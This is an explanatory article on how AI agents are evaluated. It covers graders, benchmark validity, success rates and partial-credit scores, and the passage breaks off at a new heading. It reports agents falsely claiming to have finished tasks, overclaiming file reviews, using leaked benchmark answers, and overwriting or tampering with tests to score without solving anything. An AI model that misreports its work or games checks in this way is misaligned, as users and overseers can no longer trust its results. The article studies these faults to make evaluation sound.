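# How AI agents are judged on the tasks they are given: success rates, benchmarks and the capabilities behind the results

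## What it means for an agent to complete a task

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops or is stopped. People use agents to repair software, search the web, answer customers and steer robots. Evaluators give an agent tasks and count how many it finishes. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as finishing and what to conclude about the agent from the count.

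The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf") with one from Anthropic, which stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. The paper criticizes researchers for using one word for systems with quite different abilities, which makes results hard to compare. For evaluation, the most important feature of an agent is that it works in a loop, where each action affects what it encounters next. An early mistake can therefore cause growing damage, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer to a single question.

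### The loop in an everyday case

Suppose a customer writes to an airline and asks to move a Tuesday flight to Thursday. The language model produces only text, so it cannot access the airline's records directly. The software around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, gives it the customer's message, the airline's rules and a list of tools, such as one that finds a reservation and one that changes it. The model writes a request to find the reservation. The harness runs the request on the booking database and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then requests a list of Thursday's flights, selects one, requests the change, reads the confirmation and writes a closing message to the customer.

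The environment is whatever the agent acts on, here the database and the customer. A run is one attempt at the task, from the first message to the last. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript" or "trace". It also notes that testing an agent always means testing the model and the harness together.

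An agent's run can end in several ways. In *GABench* (2026), a set of graph-analysis tasks, the agent either submits its work or reaches a limit on steps. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark that covers eight environments, divides endings into more categories. The agent may exceed the length of text the model can take in, write its reply in the wrong format, choose an action that does not exist, or use up its turns. If none of these happens, the run counts as "complete". This means only that the run ended normally, and the agent's answer may still be wrong.

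Agents can also fail to report a task they have completed. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that move about in simulated scenes and must report when they have finished. Some brought the scene to the required condition but then kept moving without reporting it. Reaching the goal is therefore a separate event from the agent recognising that it has done so.

### The formal description

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process. A decision process is a series of choices, each of which changes the situation. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action, not on how the situation came about. "Partially observable" means the agent sees only part of the situation. Liu and colleagues give the process six parts.

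| Part | Meaning | In the airline case |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | Every condition the environment can be in | All bookings, seats and fares |
| Actions (A) | Everything the agent can do | Tool calls and messages to the customer |
| Transitions (T) | What each action does to the state | The change request frees the Tuesday seat and takes a Thursday one |
| Reward (R) | The score for the result | 1 if the right passenger holds the right seat, otherwise 0 |
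| Instructions (U) | The tasks, as the agent receives them | The customer's request |
| Observations (O) | What the agent sees after acting | The text that a tool returns |

*Trial and Error* (2024), a paper on training agents, shows how the parts fit together over time. The agent receives an instruction u and produces a first action a₁. The action changes the hidden state, and the environment returns an observation o₁. The agent draws each later action from a probability distribution, its policy, which depends on the instruction and on everything it has done and seen so far. The trajectory is then

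e = (u, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, oₙ₋₁, aₙ)

and a final reward r(u, e) between 0 and 1 closes the run, with 1 standing for success. *AgentGym* (2024) uses nearly the same scheme but has the model write out a thought before each action, a common habit in agent design.

The airline agent's task is partially observable. The agent sees only the database records it requests, as they stood when it requested them, and has to infer the rest from its own history. Some failures therefore happen because the agent didn't look up information it needed.

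Published versions of the scheme differ in two places that affect grading, one of which is the transition function. *AgentGym* treats it as deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, allows for chance. For example, a command to turn off the lights might work 90% of the time and do nothing the other 10% because of network delay or a system error. In such an environment, an agent can do everything right and still fail. Since the model's own choices usually involve chance as well, a single run is weak evidence about an agent.

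Papers also differ in how they define the reward. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tool servers that change over time, the reward depends only on the state of the environment. *Trial and Error* computes its final reward from the instruction and the whole trajectory. A reward based only on the state doesn't reflect the steps the agent took or anything it said along the way.

### Why the outcome counts and not the text

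An agent completes a task when it reaches a desired state or meets criteria set in advance, according to *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025). Language models used to be tested mainly on what they wrote, which the paper compares to examining an engine. It compares testing an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions.

One reason to judge an agent by the state is that it can reach the same state in many ways. It can find the customer's reservation by name or by booking number, and can check Thursday's flights before or after it reads the fare rules. A grader that compared the trajectory with a model answer would mark down good work that took different steps. Liu and colleagues recount that several earlier programming tests judged a program by whether it worked rather than by its resemblance to a reference solution.

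Agents often say they have completed a task when they have not. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded customer-service runs for such false claims. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs, 47% of the failed retail runs and 3% of the failed telecom runs. The telecom rate may be lower because a simulated user could check the state independently, though Advani says more environments of that kind are needed before calling this the cause. The labels are approximate because they were based on patterns in the agents' closing messages, but a human check of 200 failed runs agreed with them 91.5% of the time.

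Reading the trajectory more carefully does not easily solve this problem. Advani had five language models judge whether runs had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from true ones, no judge scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts, even when given the full task specification. The judges took confident closing language as a sign of completion, but such language is also common in false successes.

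Successful steps are also weak evidence that a task is complete. *RUIBench* (2026) tested agents that operate robots and found that single actions can succeed while the task as a whole fails. In most failed runs, the agent still claimed to have completed the task. A fresh judge could spot most of these false claims from the final images alone, which the agent had already received.

Some tasks leave little to inspect afterwards. For example, an agent asked to read forty files and report problems leaves the files unchanged. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked the record of actions instead. They asked agents to review every file in a collection and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those runs,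 its report either claimed a full review or did not say that the review was incomplete. A grader should therefore rely on evidence that does not come from the agent's own account.

Judging by outcomes can also miss part of a task, as an example in *EnvOpt* (2026) shows. In two runs of the same task, the agent had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report the delivery status accurately. Both times, it tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. One agent admitted the error, while the other said it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and finished the delivery, and both received full reward because the automatic check covered only the final state. The flaw was in this check rather than in judging by outcomes generally, since accurate reporting was part of the task and the check left it out.

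### Usefulness first, then capabilities

Success at tasks became the main measure of agents early on. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey, proposed evaluating agents on four dimensions: utility, sociability, values and the ability to keep evolving. Utility, or usefulness in getting work done, comes first because agents mostly serve as assistants to whom people delegate tasks. Its primary metric is the success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes. An agent succeeds if it achieves the stated objectives or "attains expected scores", which seems to mean the scores the test's designer was looking for, not a statistical average over many runs. According to the survey, agents should also finish within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost.

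Xi and colleagues write that evaluators can also attribute outcomes to the agent's "foundational capabilities", six in their list, on which task success depends. An airline may be able to decide from a success rate whether to let an agent handle its bookings, but a developer also needs to know what to repair, which the rate does not show. Mohammadi and colleagues report the same complaint about task completion, that it gives little detailed insight into failures.

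The survey describes most of the six in earlier chapters, though not always under the same names, and has no separate chapter on decision-making. Here is what each one means in plain terms.

Environmental comprehension is an agent's ability to infer the state of its surroundings from what it observes. An airline agent that mistakes a waitlisted booking for a confirmed one will leave the customer without a seat, even if it does everything else well.

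Reasoning is the ability to draw sound conclusions from evidence. Suppose the rules allow a refund up to 24 hours before departure, and the flight leaves in 20 hours. An agent that reads both facts correctly and still grants the refund has failed at reasoning.

Planning means breaking a task into smaller ones, putting them in a workable order and revising the order when things change. For example, an agent asked to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday has planned badly if it cancels the Tuesday flight before checking whether Thursday has any seats.

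Decision-making is choosing the next action from those available, one of which is to stop. An agent may find a flight that meets every condition but keep searching for a better one until its turns run out.

Tool use covers knowing which tool suits a job and how to call it. Liu and colleagues show a run in which an agent queried a database and got an error because a column name contained spaces and needed special quotation marks. The agent read the error message and fixed the column name, then hit the same problem with the table name and fixed that too. An agent that could not correct the query would have failed the task even if it knew what to look up.

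Embodied action is the ability to perceive, move through and alter a physical or simulated space. A kitchen robot may know which drawer holds the cup but still drop the cup on the way to the table. Not every task requires all six abilities. The airline agent, for example, doesn't need embodied action.

The list is one of several ways to divide things up. Mohammadi and colleagues combine planning and reasoning, and add memory and collaboration between agents. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions of a different kind, including autonomy and coherence over time. Memory is the oddest omission from the six, since Xi and colleagues give it its own section elsewhere in the survey.

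### From a task to an explanation

Put together, the proposal makes evaluation a chain of six links, each of which answers its own question.

- Task: what did someone ask for, and what would count as done?
- Run: what did this agent do on this attempt?
- Grade: did the attempt meet the criteria, or how many of them?
- Average: how well does the agent do over many runs and many tasks?
- Comparison: does it do better than another agent under the same conditions?
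- Explanation: why did it succeed or fail?

Errors in how a task is set up carry over into the results. If the task is vague, the grade depends partly on luck, and averaging many such grades does not fix the problem. If two agents are run in different harnesses, the difference in their scores may come from the harnesses rather than the agents.

The last link is the least secure. Xi and colleagues say that evaluators can attribute outcomes to capabilities, and they point to tests of single capabilities, but they give no procedure for using those tests to explain an outcome. If an agent does poorly on a planning test and also fails to rebook a flight, someone still has to show that poor planning caused the failure.

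A case from *AgentBench* shows how hard it can be to tell which capability an agent lacked when it failed. The task was to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop in a simulated bathroom. One agent, running the model gpt-3.5-turbo, opened cabinet 1, found a cloth and closed the cabinet. It then tried to examine cabinet 2 without first going there, and was told that cabinet 1 was closed. It reopened cabinet 1, found the cloth again, and kept repeating these steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to planning, saying that the model "gradually lost sight of the original plan". That may be right, but the agent's written thoughts include the plan to look in the next cabinet on nearly every repetition. The agent seems to have missed that the reply meant it was still at cabinet 1, which would be a failure of comprehension. Someone else might blame memory, which is not one of the six capabilities.

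## How a finished run is graded

A grader is the procedure that turns an agent's finished run into a verdict or a score. It can be a few lines of code, a second language model or a person who reads the work. All of these make mistakes, so the success rate reflects the grader's errors as well as the agent's.

### Five kinds of grader

| Grader | What it needs | What it tends to miss | Where the cost falls |
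|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a reference answer | One short correct answer | Correct answers in other words; how the agent got there | Almost nothing per run |
| Tests | Work that a computer can execute | Faults that no test covers; readability | Writing and checking the tests |
| Comparison of final states | An environment the evaluator can reset and inspect | The agent's conduct along the way | Writing tasks with a known right ending |
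| Rubric applied by a language model | Written criteria and a judge whose errors someone has measured | Small factual errors, unless the judge can check sources | Criteria, model calls and human labels |
| Expert judgement | People who know the work | Consistency from one reviewer to the next | Hours of skilled time |

Matching suits questions with one short answer, such as a date or a price. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, uses it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways matching goes wrong. A grader that compares whole strings may reject "twelve" where the key has "12". A grader that looks for the key anywhere in the reply accepts "it is not 12" and a reply that lists every number from 1 to 20.

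Tests are the usual way to grade code. They run quickly and anyone can reuse them, but they were often written for another purpose. In SWE-bench, for example, agents try to fix real problems in open-source software, and each fix is graded with the tests that came with the original human fix. Such tests can require details that the task description left out, or pass an incomplete fix.

Good tests take a lot of work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. OpenAI later audited 27.6% of that set, chosen because models often failed those tasks. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole set, still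 had tests that reject correct solutions.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict or prompts that leave out requirements, and others have tests so thin that incomplete work passes. The best pass rate had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones.

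Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the work of writing graders by having a coding agent write them from the task alone. They measured agreement with the official graders by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their system reached 0.79 on customer-service tasks but only 0.47 on a set of command-line tasks. Language models can therefore draft graders, but someone still needs to check the drafts.

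### τ-bench and the returned water bottle

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades a run mainly by its final state. The agent serves customers of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has tools that read and change a database, and a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions hidden from the agent.

In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to calculate that the return saves 54.04 and the exchange saves 41.64, tell her both amounts, and process the return.

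The grader gives the run a reward

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome: that bottle, from that order, refunded to that credit card, with nothing else changed. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Because the factors multiply, there is no partial credit.

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
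|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes both amounts, gets a yes, returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but quotes only 54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotes both amounts, then exchanges the chair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes both amounts and returns the bottle without asking her to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The run in the last row breaks the policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before a return. The database ends up the same whether or not the customer confirms, so the run passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient. The output check is also loose enough to accept the two amounts in the wrong order, or "154.04", which contains "54.04".

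This kind of grading works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions did not specify how the customer wants her refund, the simulated customer might choose differently on each run, and the final database would differ. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and tightened the wording until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. This makes grading fast, with no need for human opinion, and lets them repeat a task many times to measure consistency with their metric pass^k.

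Even so, later audits found many faults. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and so scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent running GPT-4o.

Other faults fail agents that did the right thing, so an agent can succeed at a task without getting a reward of 1. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists airline tasks with inconsistent policies, ambiguous instructions or grading errors, including one where correct cancellations produced type errors. A revised version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), two tasks that depend on the same clause still have opposite answers, with a workaround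 permitted in one and refused in the other.

The missing confirmation is easier to repair. Zhang and colleagues tell their grader-writing agent to rely on the database whenever possible and to use the trajectory only for what the database cannot show, such as whether the agent being graded asked before acting.

### EverydayBench: fixed criteria, open answers

Many requests have more than one acceptable result. Someone who asks for a studio flat within a budget, for example, would be happy with any of several. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 77 such tasks for *EverydayBench*, ranging from shopping and travel to research and data work. For each task, they set in advance the criteria that a result must meet, 7.6 on average, and left the choice of result to the agent. At least three people had to agree on each task's criteria.

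Each criterion is graded in one of three ways. In the flat-hunting task, the agent recommends one to three properties from live listings. Code recomputes the monthly cost and the move-in cash and compares them with the limits. A language model opens the listing pages the agent cited and checks that they support the rent and the availability date. Neither check can settle the quality of the recommendation, so that is scored against a rubric.

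The model GPT-5.4 then judges the agent's work, taking into account the findings from the first two routes. It scores each part of the deliverable from 1 to 5, with written descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5. The overall score is a weighted average of these scores, and the task passes if it is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. A failed check does not automatically fail the task, since one unreachable web page may matter little overall.

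Huang and colleagues compared the grader's judgments with people's. The grader agreed with two human annotators on whether a web page supports a claim at an average κ of 0.71, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.81. On rubric scores, κ was 0.63 between the grader and people and 0.64 between people. The grader therefore matches people on the rubric about as well as they match each other, though that agreement is not very close.

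The paper also describes a test in which errors were planted in finished work, for example by changing a price or citing the wrong page. The grader caught 428 of the 472 errors (90.7%). Changed values were the hardest to catch, at 85.8%. The grader also wrongly flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims (11.7%). A judge given only the rubric caught 83.1% of the planted errors, and one given a single general prompt caught 80.7%, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for either, so the comparison is incomplete.

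Checking the sources also makes the grading harsher. The same 50 runs averaged 0.61 with the general prompt, 0.67 with the rubric alone and 0.50 with the full procedure. The full procedure also gave the most consistent scores when the same run was graded repeatedly.

The best agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, each passed 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). Across all 23 combinations of model, harness and effort setting, 32.30% of runs passed. The strongest agents mostly lost single points, and their most common research fault was a claim that went beyond the page it cited. One agent proposed a referral programme with rewards up to store credit, when the only reward mentioned in its source was a shoutout.

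These pass rates depend heavily on the 85% threshold. Opus 5.5 would pass 85.71% of tasks with a threshold of 75%, but only 11.69% with a threshold of 95%. The ranking of the agents hardly changes between 75% and 90%. The benchmark is therefore more reliable for choosing between agents than for estimating what share of everyday requests an agent can handle, because that share depends on what counts as good enough.

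### Tests compared with reviewers

Code can pass its tests and still be unusable. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, graded the same work in two ways. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the algorithmic score, METR ran the tests that accompanied the original human solution. For the holistic score, METR reviewers read the submission and judged whether the project could merge it (add it to the code) without changes.

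The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. The reviewers read 15 submissions and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests missed. The reviewers estimated that each submission that passed the tests would take 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks took human developers on average. For all 15 submissions, the estimate was 42 minutes each.

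Four submissions is a small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR addressed both problems in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), in which four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

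The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each agent's approval rate by 0.68. The maintainers' pass rate is 24 points below the tests' pass rate with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. Expert judgement may come closest to the standard that users care about, but a single expert's verdict is a noisy measurement.

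METR's results are evidence against assuming that an agent with a 60% pass rate can resolve 60% of real requests. METR does not conclude that agents can't produce mergeable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style complaints.

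### What grader error does to a success rate

Suppose a share p of an agent's runs truly succeed. The grader accepts good work at rate a and bad work at rate b. Accepted runs then come from two groups: good runs that the grader rightly accepts, a share ap of the total, and bad runs that it wrongly accepts, a share b(1 − p). The observed success rate is

q = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

and solving for p gives

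p = (q − b) / (a − b)

If a = 0.97, b = 0.10 and p = 0.60, then 60 of 100 runs are good and 40 are bad. On average, the grader accepts 58.2 of the good runs and 4 of the bad ones, so the observed rate is 0.622. The second formula recovers p as (0.622 − 0.10) / 0.87 = 0.60.

The error is only two points because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel at this value of p. With the same grader, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time scores 27.4%, one that never succeeds scores 10%, and a perfect agent scores 97%. The errors cancel exactly at p = b / (1 − a + b), here about 0.77. Scores are too high below that point and too low above it. The grader also multiplies every true difference between agents by a − b, so a 10-point lead appears as 8.7 points.

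*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for scores from language-model judges. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. To estimate a and b, an evaluator needs a sample graded by both people and the model. In one of the paper's examples, the judge accepts 90% of good answers, 30% of bad ones, and 30% of all the answers it grades. Estimating p with a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 then takes about 200 human-graded answers, however many the model grades.

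*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the limits of this correction. When a − b is small, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies every error in the estimates. A harder problem is that a and b may differ from one agent to the next. Suppose two agents truly succeed 60% of the time, but the second writes such convincing reports that the grader accepts 30% of its failures, compared with 10% of the first agent's. The second agent then scores 0.702 and the first scores 0.622. Correcting both scores with b = 0.10 widens this false gap from 8 points to about 9.

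Fiedler found this effect in real data. On biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, one judge's a − b was 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another. In one comparison that applied the same correction to two models, the corrected result ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. These were exam answers, not agent runs, but Advani found that judges take confident closing language as a sign of completion, which suggests that agents could differ in the same way.

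EverydayBench's figures for planted errors describe single claims, but a pass depends on the whole deliverable, so the figures cannot be used directly as a and b in the formula. To correct a pass rate, an evaluator needs people to grade a sample of whole runs.

### Successes that are not real

Sometimes an agent gives the correct answer without doing the work, and a grader that only checks whether the answer matches cannot detect this. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three ways this could happen in its own GAIA setup. The software stored correct answers in files that the agent could open, file locations revealed the name of the benchmark, and copies of the answers were on the public web. The researchers found that agents had often gone straight to those copies. They removed the answers from the files, hid the benchmark's name and blocked common sites that host copies.

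The same audit found faults that lowered agents' scores. A missing software component made the agent fail every task that involved a certain type of spreadsheet file.

METR checks finished runs for undeserved successes. In its 2025 comparison, it excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process for its regular measurements. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. These checks are part of why an evaluation that could in theory take a day usually takes a week or two.

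Zhu and colleagues turned such problems into a checklist for benchmark builders. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a positive grade shows the agent completed the task. The leaked GAIA answers violate task validity, and tests that check too little violate outcome validity. Of ten well-known benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with how they reported results. The paper also measured how much scores changed because of some of these flaws and others in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark.

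| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing, or printing out the whole database, passes some tasks | Up to 40% without real work |
| WebArena (websites) | Loose string matching and an unchecked language-model judge | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| SWE-Lancer (paid software jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers but not their arrangement | About 31 points too high |
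| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5% too high |

Builders could have caught several of these flaws with little effort. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the τ-bench flaw in minutes. The checklist recommends running a program that carries out the known correct solution, which shows whether a task is solvable. Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach would have protected SWE-Lancer. Builders have been slow to take such precautions, since Zhang and colleagues describe a later exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving a task, again because the agent could tamper with the environment where the tests ran.

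EverydayBench departs from the checklist by grading against live web pages. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on websites that keep changing, and 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks had stopped working for that reason. Huang and colleagues use live pages on purpose, because a recommendation with an outdated price is of little use to the person who asked. When they graded the same finished work again 30 days later, its average score had fallen from 68.98% to 61.42%. When they instead did new runs of three agents a month apart and graded each batch right away, scores did not systematically decline and the ranking stayed the same. Live pages can therefore work as evidence if grading follows soon after the run, but regrading old runs fairly with a better judge requires saved copies of the pages.

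## Success rate and expected score

Once a grader has scored every run, an evaluator has to combine the scores. Call a run's score r, where 0 means the agent achieved nothing that counts and 1 means it completed the task. The success rate is the share of runs with r = 1. The expected score is the average of r, with partial credit included. For N tasks with one run each,

success rate = (number of tasks with r = 1) / N

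expected score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) gives both formulas and recommends reporting the graded score alongside the success rate wherever an environment provides one. Both numbers are estimates of the average an agent would reach over an unlimited number of tasks of the same kind, since a benchmark contains only a sample of them.

If r can only be 0 or 1, as in τ-bench, the two measures are the same number. Otherwise the expected score is at least as high as the success rate, because a half-finished task adds to the first sum and not to the second. If S is the success rate and m is the average score of the runs that fell short,

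expected score = S + (1 − S)m

so the gap between the two depends on how much credit the failures collect.

### Four designs for partial credit

The first design counts the requirements that a result meets. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, in which an agent reads a request and buys something. The reward is

r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + price) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

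where "price" is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. In one request, a customer wants black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. That makes two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys waterproof, soft-soled sneakers for 80 dollars in red earns 3/4. The factor r_type lies between 0 and 1 and lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, can both be cruelty-free and come in packs of two.

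A customer who wanted black and blue may not think of red sneakers as three-quarters right. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ShopSimulator*, a Chinese successor with products from Taobao, compared this additive reward with a multiplicative one:

r = r_type × (share of attributes matched) × (share of options matched) × price

Under the multiplicative rule, the red sneakers earn 0 because they match none of the requested options. Sneakers in the right colour that aren't waterproof earn 1/2, compared with 3/4 under the additive rule. An agent running GPT-5 averaged 59.46 out of 100 under the additive rule and 36.58 under the multiplicative one, and fully succeeded in 32.65% of runs. An expected score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula used to calculate it.

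The multiplicative rule also worked better as a training signal in every setting tested in the paper. *VH-GPO* (2026), another paper on training agents, rewards only a perfect purchase during training but still reports both the average WebShop score and the success rate.

A full success earns 1 under either rule, so a success rate cannot exceed the matching expected score. Readers can use this to check published tables. In one setting, *ShopSimulator* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro with a success rate of 29.10% and a multiplicative score of 23.75, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

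A second design suits questions whose answer is a set. AgentBench uses it for questions about a large database of facts, while its other environments use success rates, rewards, game progress or step success. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the agent found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

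Suppose four airports meet a condition, and the agent lists five, of which three are correct. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. Listing every airport in the world would raise recall to 1 but reduce precision to almost 0, so F1 would fall too.

The third design gives credit for the share of correct steps. It needs a reference for each step, which again raises the problem that agents can reach the same result by different routes. One of Xu's formulas compares each of an agent's actions with the action at the same position in a reference plan. If no action in the plan comes twice in a row, an agent that makes one harmless extra look-up at the start and then follows the plan perfectly would match at no position and score 0, even though it completed the task.

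*AgentBoard*, a benchmark of nine environments, avoids this by checking states rather than actions. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, split each task into subgoals by hand. To put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. With K subgoals, the progress rate after step t is

progress at t = the highest value, over all states up to t, of (subgoals met in that state) / K

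Opening the fridge raises progress from 0 to 0.25. The agent can wander between subgoals without penalty. For tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet, the score is instead the similarity between the current table and the finished one.

The progress rate records the highest value an agent reaches, not its final state, so an agent that fills in most of a spreadsheet correctly and then wipes it keeps its credit. The measure matches people's impressions of progress. Four raters scored 60 trajectories for each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic score, and their scores correlated with it at above 0.95 on every task. However, the raters co-wrote the paper, and they judged progress, not whether the result was useful.

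Writing subgoals and the code to check them is slow. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, write each subgoal as a sentence, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and have a language model judge from the trajectory whether the agent met it. Progress is the share of subgoals judged met. Evaluators can also calculate a success rate from the same judgments by counting a run as a success only if the agent met every subgoal.

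### When the measures rank agents in opposite orders

Suppose agent A meets 80% of the requirements on every task, while agent B completes 60% of its tasks and meets none of the requirements on the rest. A has an expected score of 0.8 but a success rate of 0, because it never completes a task. B has 0.6 on both measures. The two measures therefore rank the agents in opposite order.

Milder reversals occur in published results.

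| Benchmark | Agent | Partial-credit score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Trained on human demonstrations | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| WebShop | The same, then trained by trial and error | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| AgentBoard, household tasks | GPT-4 | 65.5 | 43.3% |
| AgentBoard, household tasks | AgentLM-70b | 58.4 | 50.7% |
| ShopSimulator (additive) | Claude-4-Sonnet | 61.46 | 31.52% |
| ShopSimulator (additive) | GPT-5 | 59.46 | 32.65% |

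Further training with the partial-credit reward cut the WebShop agent's average run from 9.4 pages to 4.8. The agent learned to collect the easier credit, improving on product type, attributes and price but getting worse at choosing options such as size and colour, where its score fell from 45.2 to 38.9. Its success rate fell by only 0.4 points, or two tasks out of 500, so the safer reading is that the extra training raised the overall score without producing more correct purchases.

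*AgentBoard* reports another reversal, between two sizes of the model CodeLlama. The larger one made more progress on average (30.0 against 25.8) but succeeded less often (7.6% against 10.0%). Ma and colleagues attribute this to its often failing to issue the "finish" action in tool tasks, and they count it in favour of the progress rate, which is less sensitive to such quirks. That makes sense for a developer who wants to know what a model can nearly do, but an agent that never submits its work has still failed a user who needs the result.

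Progress rates are most useful where almost every agent fails. Two of the weakest models in *AgentBoard*, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, had success rates of 2.1% and 3.9%, which barely separates them. Their progress rates were further apart, at 18.9 and 24.6.

The choice between the agents depends on how much unfinished work is worth to the person delegating. Let w be the value of a result that meets 80% of the requirements, where a complete result is worth 1. Agent A then delivers w per task and agent B delivers 0.6, so A is the better choice whenever w is above 0.6. If the task is to collect ten sources for a report, eight good ones may be worth nearly 0.8, and the expected score is a fair guide. The success rate is the better guide for a task such as moving a flight, where an agent could complete 80% of the steps but produce nothing of value because it cancelled the old seat without booking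 a new one.

### Counting the cost of failure

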